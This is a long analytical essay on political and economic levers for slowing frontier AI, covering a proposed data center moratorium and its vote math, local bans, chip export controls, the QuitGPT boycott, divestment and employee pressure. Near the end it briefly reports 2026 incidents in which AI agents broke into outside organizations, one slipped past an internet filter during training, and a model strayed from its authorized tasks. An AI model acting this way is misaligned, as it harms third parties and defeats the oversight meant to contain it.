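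Congress could control frontier AI through a yearly funding vote only if the government were its only lawful developer, as it is the only lawful owner of nuclear weapons. Congress would first have to ban private companies from developing frontier AI, which is now legal.

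## Stopping private AI by law: moratoriums, permits and chips

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced it in the House in June (H.R. 9442). The bill would stop companies from building data centers to train and run AI models until Congress passed another law lifting the moratorium.

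### What the bill would halt

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines a site as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill doesn't define. The definition also includes any site, whatever its use, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. This second test would cover some supercomputers that have nothing to do with AI.

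Twenty megawatts is a low threshold. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. An American household uses about 1.2 kilowatts on average, so a typical center draws around 120 megawatts, six times the threshold.

On the day the bill became law, companies would have to stop work on planned and unfinished data centers. They could keep running existing centers but couldn't upgrade them. The bill doesn't define upgrading, but its definition of a data center includes the equipment inside, so the ban would probably cover replacing old chips with faster ones.

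To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass laws requiring federal approval of AI products before their release. It would also have to adopt policies aimed at preventing AI from displacing workers and sharing the companies' wealth with the public. New data centers would have to create union jobs, and they could not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or take government subsidies. Nearby communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

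No law could guarantee some of the conditions for lifting the moratorium, such as that a data center will never raise a household's bill. But a later Congress with enough votes could end the moratorium without meeting them, so the conditions are in effect an opening position for a negotiation.

The bill would change who needs that negotiation. Companies can now build without any action from Congress, but under the moratorium they would need Congress to act, as the Air Force did when it wanted new missiles. While 41 senators can now block a moratorium, a different 41 could then block its repeal, and the industry would need 60 votes to start building again.

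The bill is weak on enforcement. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for a company that builds anyway. An administration that disliked the law could also choose to do little to enforce it.

The bill also contains an export ban, because a company that couldn't build in Virginia might otherwise ship its chips to a new site abroad. The Commerce Department would have to forbid exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. The ban would start at once, before the United States had passed those laws itself, so at first probably no country would qualify to receive the exports. It would continue after the moratorium ended.

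### The votes after November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, while Donald Trump, a Republican, remained president. From January they will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, the most they have won there since 1990, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Skinner (2026) reported in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* that three House races were still undecided on December 2. The table shows how far a moratorium could get if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

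| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 41 to spare |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 short |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 5 to spare |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 short |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 short |

Even if Democrats won all three open House races, they would be 28 votes short of overriding a veto there. They could change the Senate's rules so that a simple majority can end debate, but that wouldn't help against a veto. Trump's administration has promoted data centers, and after the election he told the New York Times, "I have total veto power," according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026).

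The 259 Democrats outnumber the 245 House members who voted against producing the MX missile in 1982, but they can't stop a private data center by themselves.

Far fewer than 259 House members support a moratorium. The official copy of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists eight cosponsors, while *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) counted nine. In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee was about to vote on data center legislation and that a moratorium was not under consideration. The bill will also lapse when the new Congress begins in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

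The election may have changed some minds. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to a post quoted in Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis, which found that the strongest supporters of faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats. These losses are weaker evidence than they look, because Republicans lost all over the country, mostly over prices and the Iran war, and many of them supported data centers.

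### The call of November 17 and what followed

At an event outside the Capitol on November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the moratorium. The environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted the event. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) names Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine, as well as members-elect Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan.

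The group was small, but some of the bill's supporters will hold positions in January that could help it. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides which bills reach the House floor. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its top Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, called for a national moratorium in June (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). If both men become chairmen, as seems likely, the House could well vote on a moratorium in 2027.

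Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget. A government study identified an area of the department's land nearly the size of Montana that might suit data centers, according to ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*. The administration wants companies to build on public land partly to get around state and local opposition, according to a 2026 article in American Journal News, a site that favors Democrats, titled *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*. Maxine Dexter, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill in November to ban data centers on public land. Pingree's subcommittee could instead add a funding rider that forbids the department to spend money on leasing land for data centers, though this would not affect private land. The Senate and Trump would still have to accept the rider,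 but it would be part of a bill he needs to keep the department open.

At least one Republican senator wants a national moratorium as well. On November 11 Josh Hawley of Missouri listed it among the things Senate Republicans should do in the six weeks before they lost their majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) suggested two possible Republican allies, Roger Marshall of Kansas and Jon Husted of Ohio. Marshall had said only that he would support local moratoriums, and Husted wanted data centers to pay for their own power. Both had just lost their seats, so neither can supply any of the four missing votes in the next Senate.

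Two days after the Democrats' press conference, the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would make it easier to get federal permits for pipelines and other large projects. The bill still needed House approval. Fourteen Democrats voted for it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, as did an independent who sits with them, according to Truthdig's *Schumer Gives Trump a Legislative Victory*, an angry opinion piece. Faster permits also help wind farms, solar farms and power lines, so the vote wasn't simply a favor to data centers. But it shows that the senators who want a construction halt don't yet speak for their party.

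Supporters might put the moratorium into a spending bill that the president wants for other reasons, as opponents of nuclear testing did in 1992. Democrats would need four Republican senators to get the bill to a vote, and Trump would have to want the rest of it badly enough to sign it. If he vetoed it, part of the government might close. Supporters would need 218 House members who thought a construction halt was worth that, and they almost certainly don't have them at present.

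A tax has better prospects in the Senate, because a budget bill can pass there with a simple majority. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, has drafted a tax on data centers' gross revenue but left the rate blank. It also reports that Ruben Gallego of Arizona has proposed 10%. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, would tax away any state or local incentives a data center had received. Trump could veto any of these, and a tax would slow construction rather than stop it.

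### China, jobs and tax revenue

Opponents of the moratorium most often cite competition with China. The Los Angeles Times reported in March that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag," and that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed. Anti-nuclear campaigners answered a similar objection in the 1980s by making their proposed test bans conditional on Soviet restraint.

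The Sanders bill contains no such condition, so American construction would stop whatever China did. Yet its opening section quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both said they would support a slowdown if others slowed down too. The export ban would deny Chinese companies American chips, but they would continue to train models on Chinese chips and the chips they already had. Since the United States has much more AI computing than China, its lead would probably shrink over several years rather than disappear at once.

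The sponsors could add a condition about China. A halt to construction suits such a condition fairly well because satellite images can show a large data center being built, along with its power lines and cooling equipment. No instrument detects the training of an AI model the way seismic instruments detect a nuclear test. The US and Chinese governments would still have to agree on what counts as a data center.

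The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and cost local governments billions of dollars in tax revenue. The job figure is hard to believe as a count of existing jobs, because open data centers would keep their staff. Construction workers would be hurt most, because building a data center takes a large workforce for a year or more, while a finished one employs few people for its size. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, lobbied for the November permitting bill. Sanders's conditions about union labor would help construction workers only after the moratorium ended.

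The tax argument is stronger. Some counties tax the computers inside a data center as well as the building, and computers lose their taxable value within a few years. If owners couldn't upgrade them, those counties would collect less each year even if no data center closed.

Townhall, a conservative site, argues more broadly that politicians who failed to modernize the grid are to blame for high electricity bills, and that blocking new technology would slow economic growth without fixing the problem. It has a point about the grid, which would need new lines and power plants even without AI. But residents can object to a large new customer on the grid without first settling who neglected it.

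### Zoning boards and power lines

Local officials have stopped data centers without waiting for Congress. A developer who wants to build on farmland usually has to ask a county or town board to rezone it. The board holds a public hearing and then votes. Its members often win their seats by only a few hundred votes. A board can also adopt a moratorium, which pauses all applications while it writes new rules.

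The developer then needs electricity. The local utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load and works out who should pay for new ones. Connecting the site can take years, partly because large transformers are in short supply. The developer can avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on the site, but then it normally needs an air pollution permit and a pipeline, and neighbors can contest both.

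By March 2026, local governments had passed about 54 data center moratoriums, and legislators in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills, according to a count by the research group Good Jobs First, reported in Common Dreams' *With First-of-Its-Kind Bill, Sanders and AOC Propose Moratorium*. In November, American Journal News wrote, without giving a source, that hundreds of municipalities had banned data centers. New York was considering what would be the first statewide ban.

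Voters also decided many ballot measures that month. Edwards counted 41 in 10 states and Mayer Brown counted at least 50 in 13, and both found that voters favored restrictions nearly every time. The counts probably differ because they included different small local questions.

Nobody seems to have a good current figure for how much construction this has prevented. Common Dreams cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects between May 2024 and March 2025. That is a little under a tenth of what Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet plan to invest in 2026. The estimate includes projects that were only delayed, so the amount stopped for good is smaller. But most of the local bans came after March 2025, so today's total is probably much higher.

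Even Texas, which usually welcomes the industry, had a data center pause in August 2026 under its Republican governor, Greg Abbott. He lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa in November, according to International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026). A governor can often order a pause much faster than a legislature can pass one, but a successor can usually end it as quickly.

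The Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey have announced stricter rules for data centers instead of a halt. Tim Profeta, an energy specialist at Duke University, told Edwards that he wouldn't be surprised if new Democratic leaders ordered a pause, but that he expected them to look for ways to allow responsible development.

### A site, a supply of computers, or a model

These measures stop different things, and someone whose main worry is AI itself should care a lot about the last column below.

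| Measure | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| A county refuses to rezone land | One site | Building in other counties |
| A utility can't supply the power | One site, or growth in one region | Building elsewhere, or with private power plants |
| A state moratorium | New data centers in that state | Building in other states and abroad |
| The Sanders bill | New data centers and upgrades nationwide | Training and use of models on existing machines |
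| Export controls on chips | Unlicensed sales to certain countries | Sales at home and to most allies |
| A worldwide halt to making AI chips | New AI computers everywhere | Use of the chips already installed |
| A required license to train large models | Unlicensed training runs | Use of models already trained |

The license in the last row is the only measure in the table that would apply directly to training, and no American law now requires it.

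Even the Sanders bill would leave companies with a great deal of computing power. They use some of their machines to answer customers' requests and the rest for research and training. A company that couldn't add machines could still build a more capable model by moving some from serving customers to training, though it would be reluctant to do so because it would lose revenue.

Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of about five to 14 months. If the eight-month rate continued for two years, a company with the same machines could train a model that would have required eight times as many at the start. A freeze on construction might slow this progress,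 because researchers need spare computers to test new methods. A freeze would therefore slow AI development, perhaps by a lot, but would not stop it.

### Chips

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, argues in its *Theory of Change* that nearly all the chips used to train AI come from one chain of companies. The American company Nvidia designs them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuits onto silicon with light. PauseAI argues that if any of the three paused, the entire AI industry would pause. It therefore proposes to lobby the companies and the governments that have power over them.

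The argument is weaker for Nvidia than for TSMC or ASML. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and AMD sells them too, so AI companies could keep going without Nvidia, though they would be badly short of chips. But TSMC makes most of those rival chips as well as Nvidia's, and few factories elsewhere could replace it. ASML is the only company that sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

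The industry would not stop at once, contrary to PauseAI's claim. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it had, at least while it could get parts and repairs. If TSMC stopped making AI chips, data centers would run on the chips already installed, which last for several years. A halt in the chip supply would mostly freeze the amount of computing power, as the Sanders bill would, but in nearly every country at the same time.

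Persuading these companies to stop voluntarily looks hopeless, because AI has made all three of them much richer. Governments are a more realistic target, since they already block some of these sales. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a license for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines there. Under rules like these, a sale is illegal unless officials approve it, so this one kind of private transaction needs the government's consent, just as a missile program needs funding from Congress.

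Private ownership gave Nvidia no protection from this power. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with American limits, but in April 2025 the government required a license to export it. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and materials it could no longer use. The government didn't need a vote in Congress to require the license, or to restrict exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

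The controls have not stopped Chinese AI. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 weakened Nvidia chips that had been legal to sell to China when Nvidia designed them. Other Chinese companies have rented computers abroad, and smugglers have moved banned chips through third countries. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers by making computing scarcer and more expensive.

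For American protesters, the more serious limit is that export controls don't cover chips sold within the United States. Nvidia needs no license to sell chips to Microsoft for a data center in Wisconsin, and Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to require one. Like the moratorium, that law would need 60 votes in the Senate and would face a veto.

The president also controls how strictly officials apply the export rules. The administration approved chip sales to Chinese buyers without a vote in Congress, so constituents had no roll call to watch. The Sanders bill would remove that discretion by requiring the Commerce Department to refuse approval.

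### Objections to data centers and objections to AI

Many people who oppose data centers have no particular objection to AI. They worry about electricity bills, water, noise and secret deals between developers and local officials. Others fear that AI will take their jobs or escape human control, and they would object to a data center even if it were quiet and solar-powered.

Polls don't separate the two groups well. In an ABC News poll reported by American Journal News, 72% of Americans opposed data centers in their own communities and 66% opposed building more anywhere in the country. The small gap suggests that most of the opposition isn't about noise and scenery. But people can also oppose distant data centers because a large customer can raise electricity prices across a whole region.

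The two groups can support the same moratorium, but different laws would satisfy them. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced the GRID Act, which would require new data centers that need at least 20 megawatts to use their own power instead of the public grid. Edwards reports that another bill, the GRID Savings Act, would make those that need at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause. Either law might protect households from higher electricity bills, but neither would prevent a company from training a more dangerous model. Large AI companies have already pledged to build or buy new power for their data centers. If they do, many of their current opponents may lose interest.

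In August, for example, Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, proposed a data center moratorium for his state just after meeting residents near the planned site of an OpenAI data center. According to Newsweek, he would exempt projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, don't pollute or make noise, and don't involve confidentiality agreements or special deals for the developer. OpenAI could meet all of these conditions and still train any model it chose there.

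A law requiring federal approval for new models would have the opposite problem. It might satisfy people who are afraid of AI, but families near a data center would still hear its fans at night.

Sanders tried to keep both groups together by putting both kinds of demand into one bill. If the bill came close to passing, the industry's obvious response would be to offer to meet the cheaper demands by paying for the power, cleaning up the water and letting communities say no. Members of Congress could accept and tell most of their angry constituents that they had won, much as some House members in 1983 could point to their vote for the nuclear freeze after funding the MX missile. People who worry about AI itself would have to persuade their allies in advance to refuse any deal that left out federal approval of models, and a family whose electricity bill had just gone down might see no reason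 to refuse.

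## Pressure on investors, customers and employees

Protesters can also bypass the government and appeal to the people who pay for AI or build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over large corporations than researchers who write papers about AI risk. Customers, workers and investors can act without the votes of 60 senators. But a company will give in to them only if it expects to lose less by doing so than by holding out.

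### When a company gives in

The political scientist Joseph Luders built a model of that decision from the history of the American civil rights movement. In *Conclusion* (Luders, 2012), the last chapter of his book on the subject, he distinguishes disruption costs, which are what the target loses while a protest continues, such as sales lost to a boycott, from concession costs, which are what it would lose by agreeing to the demands. He argues that the relative size of the two generally predicts how the target responds.

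| | Conceding is cheap | Conceding is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption is expensive | The target gives in | The target wavers |
| Disruption is cheap | The target does what others around it do | The target resists |

Suppose a sit-in costs a Southern department store $2,000 a week and the owner expects it to last 20 weeks, for an expected disruption cost of $40,000. The owner should agree to serve Black customers at the lunch counter if doing so would drive away $15,000 of other business, but should hold out if white customers threaten a boycott that would cost $100,000. Because third parties can change the decision in this way, *The Calculus of Compromise* (Luders, 2012), an earlier chapter, applies the costs of disruption and concession to them as well as to the businesses and officials that protesters confronted.

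The disruption cost of a subscription boycott is roughly the number of customers who cancel, times the yearly price, times the number of years they stay away.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

A group of left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties started QuitGPT in late January 2026. They were angry that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to Donald Trump's super PAC, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review. By mid-February about 17,000 people had signed up. The campaign grew much faster at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Trump administration broke with Anthropic over limits on military AI.

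The campaign's best-known figures measure more than cancellations. The 2.5 million people it claimed in early March included some who had only pledged to stop using the app or had shared news of the boycott, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). A commenter in the online discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the campaign's website offered several boxes and seemed to count anyone who ticked one. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that the later figure of four million is partly based on how often people shared posts.

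In their one estimate of actual cancellations, the organizers told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, that they had "directly caused" more than 200,000. The interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, notes that Psst.org did not verify this. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. The table compares three assumptions with OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November.

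| Assumption | Paying customers lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organizers' estimate is right | 200,000 | $48 million | 0.1% |
| 10 million users leave and 5% of them were paying | 500,000 | $120 million | 0.24% |
| All 4.5 million claimed supporters were paying and canceled | 4.5 million | $1.08 billion | 2.2% |

The boycott costs OpenAI about as much in a year as the company takes in over eight and a half hours, by the organizers' estimate. The figure in the last row is far too high because it counts every pledge and signature as a lost subscriber. The middle row comes from *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, where Alberto called that scenario drastic in March and described the boycott at its current scale as a rounding error.

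The organizers also say these cancellations cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. That is $7,500 per cancelled subscription, or 31 years of payments. OpenAI has no public share price to check this claim against.

The number of people deleting the ChatGPT app jumped after the Pentagon deal. Alberto reports a 295% rise in the United States, while the organizers put it at almost 600%. But these percentages compare one day's deletions with an ordinary day's, so a 295% rise means that about four people deleted the app for every one who normally would. The percentages are little help in estimating how many of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users left for good.

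ChatGPT had also been losing market share before anyone organized against it. Its share of the American market for AI apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Alberto, as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok grew. But OpenAI had roughly 50 million paying customers in early March and reported about 100 million to investors in the autumn. The two figures may not count business users in the same way, but they don't suggest that a boycott has hurt the company badly.

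### What OpenAI would lose by agreeing

QuitGPT asks OpenAI's executives to stop giving money to Trump and the technology industry's super PACs. It also wants the company to bar anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The organizers say they are not an anti-AI movement.

The military demand was more expensive to meet than it looks. OpenAI's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and the administration had just punished Anthropic for insisting on the same two limits, a punishment that could cost Anthropic billions. In the model's terms, the government was the third party threatening a larger boycott of its own, and a loss of $48 million a year could not outweigh that. The organizers say Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did admit to his staff that he had handled the deal badly.

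Complying with a demand to stop building more capable models would cost far more. If a year's pause reduced OpenAI's revenue by only a tenth, the company would lose $5 billion. About 21 million subscribers, or about a fifth of all paying customers, would have to cancel for a year to cause the same loss.

Even a boycott of that size might not slow AI, because the customers would probably go to another AI company. QuitGPT recommended several replacements, including Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026). Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store. The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter, argued that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy, with one clear target and good alternatives. That advice is sensible for punishing OpenAI but not for stopping frontier AI, because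 the good alternatives to ChatGPT are other frontier models.

Leaving the free version may even save OpenAI money, since the company pays for the computing that free users consume. Large customers are a better target, as hospitals were in the boycott of General Electric. According to the organizers, one supporter collected 500 signatures at the University of Edinburgh against a contract worth over $1 million a year. Canceling it would cost OpenAI as much as losing more than 4,000 individual subscribers.

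### Selling the shares

Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, partly inspired the activists. He hoped that subscription cancellations would alarm investors and that a falling stock market would influence the president. Investors can try to apply such pressure directly by selling their shares, which campaigners call divestment.

When shareholders sell, the company doesn't have to give any money back. Someone else buys the shares, usually someone who minds the company's behavior less. Divestment can still hurt the company if the share price has to fall to attract that buyer. The buyer then earns a higher return, and the company has to offer new investors a similar return when it next raises capital. When this required return, known as the cost of capital, rises, some projects are no longer worth building.

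Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate how much the cost of capital rises for the companies that investors avoid, compared with all the others:

increase ≈ MRP × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

| Term | Meaning | Their value |
|---|---|---|
| MRP | The extra yearly return investors want for holding shares instead of safe assets | 6% |
| *V* | The targeted companies' share of the stock market's value | 27% |
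| *γ* | The share of investors' wealth that refuses to hold them | 2% |
| *ρ* | The correlation between the returns of the targeted shares and the rest | 0.93 |

The fraction *γ*/(1 − *γ*) is the ratio of investors who refuse to those who remain. If 2% refuse, each remaining investor has to absorb very little, but if 50% refuse, each has to take on the holdings of one who left. The last term measures how much the remaining investors mind holding more of the targeted shares. If those shares nearly always rise and fall with the rest of the market, *ρ* is close to 1, the term is close to zero, and a tiny discount is enough to persuade investors to swap other shares for the targeted ones.

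With these values, the increase is 0.44 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a company that had to offer investors 8% would now have to offer 8.0044%. Industry groups that promote ethical investing claim a much larger share of investors, up to 33%, but even then the increase is only 10.6 basis points. In a later summary under the same title, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) say the refusing investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

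They also checked the prediction against share prices. When a company joins an index of socially responsible American firms, its shares rise by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance.

Their targets made up about a quarter of the market. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counts 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.68% of the S&P 500's value in October. The table shows the formula's results for that percentage. The second column of results assumes that AI stocks move less closely with the rest of the market than the stocks in the original estimate did.

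| Share of wealth refusing AI | Increase if *ρ* = 0.93 | Increase if *ρ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 basis points | 3 basis points |
| 20% | 10 basis points | 37 basis points |
| 50% | 39 basis points | 149 basis points |

So a larger target makes divestment more effective, but at the present level of refusal the effect is still trivial. If the four largest builders financed all of this year's $730 billion or so of capital spending by selling shares, an extra 0.8 basis points would cost them about $59 million a year. The formula also assumes the targeted shares are about as volatile as the whole market. If AI shares are one and a half times as volatile, every figure in the table should be 2.25 times larger, but the effect in the first row would still be trivial.

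A larger group of companies is also harder for investors to avoid. A pension fund that excluded all 41 companies would give up nearly half of the index, and few trustees would accept that. The list includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, so a fund that wanted to avoid only frontier developers could keep more of the market, but this would reduce *V* and therefore the effect.

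### What frightened investors in November 2026

AI shares did fall sharply in November, but for a different reason. In the week of the midterm elections, the S&P 500's technology sector had its biggest one-day drop in more than six years. Investors feared that Democratic victories would slow data center spending, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026). The sector was then trading at 17.1 times expected earnings, down from more than 32 times in October 2025.

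A fall of that size matters far more to a company raising money than 0.8 basis points. Potential investors doubted that Anthropic could start presenting its offering to buyers in time to list in November. But the record offering went ahead that month. OpenAI was still unlisted and kept raising money privately at a reduced valuation.

The investors who sold that week were worried about their returns. Protesters were partly responsible, because local campaigns had made data centers an election issue. But once the price fell far enough, other investors bought.

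### Votes, loans and insurance

Berk and van Binsbergen think investors who want to change a company should buy its shares and vote. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's stock, persuaded larger shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. The fund argued that ExxonMobil was badly prepared for a world that would burn less oil, and that this would cost shareholders money.

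That would be much harder at Anthropic, where the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote. Even if every other shareholder supported a pause, the proposal would get only 49.9%. Founders also control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta. They don't at Amazon and Microsoft, but shareholders there have shown no wish to stop the spending.

Shareholders can also put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, though it is normally only advice to the board. The existing federal rule requires a shareholder to have held at least $25,000 of stock for a year, or less stock for longer, so someone who bought into Anthropic's offering can't submit a proposal before November 2027. Proposals can embarrass a company even when they lose. In 2024, for example, a union-backed proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote.

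Lenders have no vote, but a builder often needs their money before it can start. Opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline pressed the banks behind it, and in 2017 the Dutch bank ING sold its $120 million share of the loan. Another lender took over that share, much as another investor buys a divested stock, and the pipeline opened that June. Lenders did far more damage to the Seabrook nuclear plant when they gave up on it in 1987, after official refusals had left it idle, because nobody replaced them. Campaigners against a data center probably have a better chance of persuading its lenders if they can show that a county may refuse the permit or a utility may not deliver the power.

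Insurers could in principle be more powerful, since lenders usually won't finance an uninsured building. In late 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, because they were worried about losses that nobody could estimate. But an AI developer doesn't need liability insurance to release a model, and a rich one can set aside money for lawsuits.

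A government may take on risks that insurers won't cover, as the United States did with nuclear power. In the 1950s American insurers would together cover only about $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and utilities were unwilling to build reactors with so little insurance. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised public money for damage above what the insurers would pay.

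### Employees

An AI company can replace a subscriber or a lender more easily than it can replace an experienced researcher. Employees also know what the company is planning, and executives have to face them every day.

Google's staff used this leverage in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. In April employees wrote to their chief executive, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 people eventually signed the letter, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

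Luders's model explains this well. The contract was worth at least $9 million to Google, which had revenue of about $137 billion that year. Executives hoped it would lead to much larger military deals, so conceding cost Google more than the contract itself, but the company still didn't depend on the Pentagon. Losing even a few dozen of its best AI engineers to competitors could have cost more than conceding.

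The project continued with other contractors, and by 2026 it included Claude. Google dropped its pledge about weapons in February 2025 and has since signed a new agreement with the Pentagon. Its managers had also become less patient with protest, and in April 2024 the company fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

OpenAI employees won faster in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within days. This is the clearest evidence that AI workers can overrule a board. But they were defending a chief executive who wanted to grow quickly, and many were about to sell shares at a high price. Employees who demanded a slowdown would be asking to make their own shares less valuable.

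The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026 addressed the speed of AI development. A company that agreed to slow down would give up much more than Google did over Maven. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down alone. The similar titles suggest that Amodei may have had the letter in mind, but his essay also followed two months of alarming incidents at both companies.

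### What prompted the pauses of 2026

Between August and September, three AI companies paused or delayed some of their work.

| When it became public | Company | What it paused or delayed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest danger level for hacking |
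| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until August 28 | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and some riskier training for several weeks | Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests |
| September 15 | Meta | The release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg |
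| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had slipped past an internet filter |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks in internal tests |

Outside accounts also cite the models' behavior. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's late September pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, while OpenAI's own report cited the internet filter, and neither explanation mentions protest.

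The timing doesn't suggest that protest caused the pauses either. QuitGPT rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3. Later that month, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched to Anthropic's office, according to Transformer. They wanted the companies' leaders to commit to a pause if everyone else did the same. The first pause in the table came about five months later, and most of the others came within weeks after a specific failure.

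Protest may still have had an indirect effect. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers will worry more about lawsuits and new laws if the public already distrusts it. That would make carrying on as before riskier, while a two-week pause would do the company little harm. This is plausible, but no company document or independent report contains evidence for it. In February, Anthropic had moved in the other direction by dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

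Some activists have tried to shame the companies directly. In 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week, but DeepMind kept developing its models. He told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that one-day protests don't pressure a company and that activists have to come every day and be "actually annoying."

### Should there be a movement at all?

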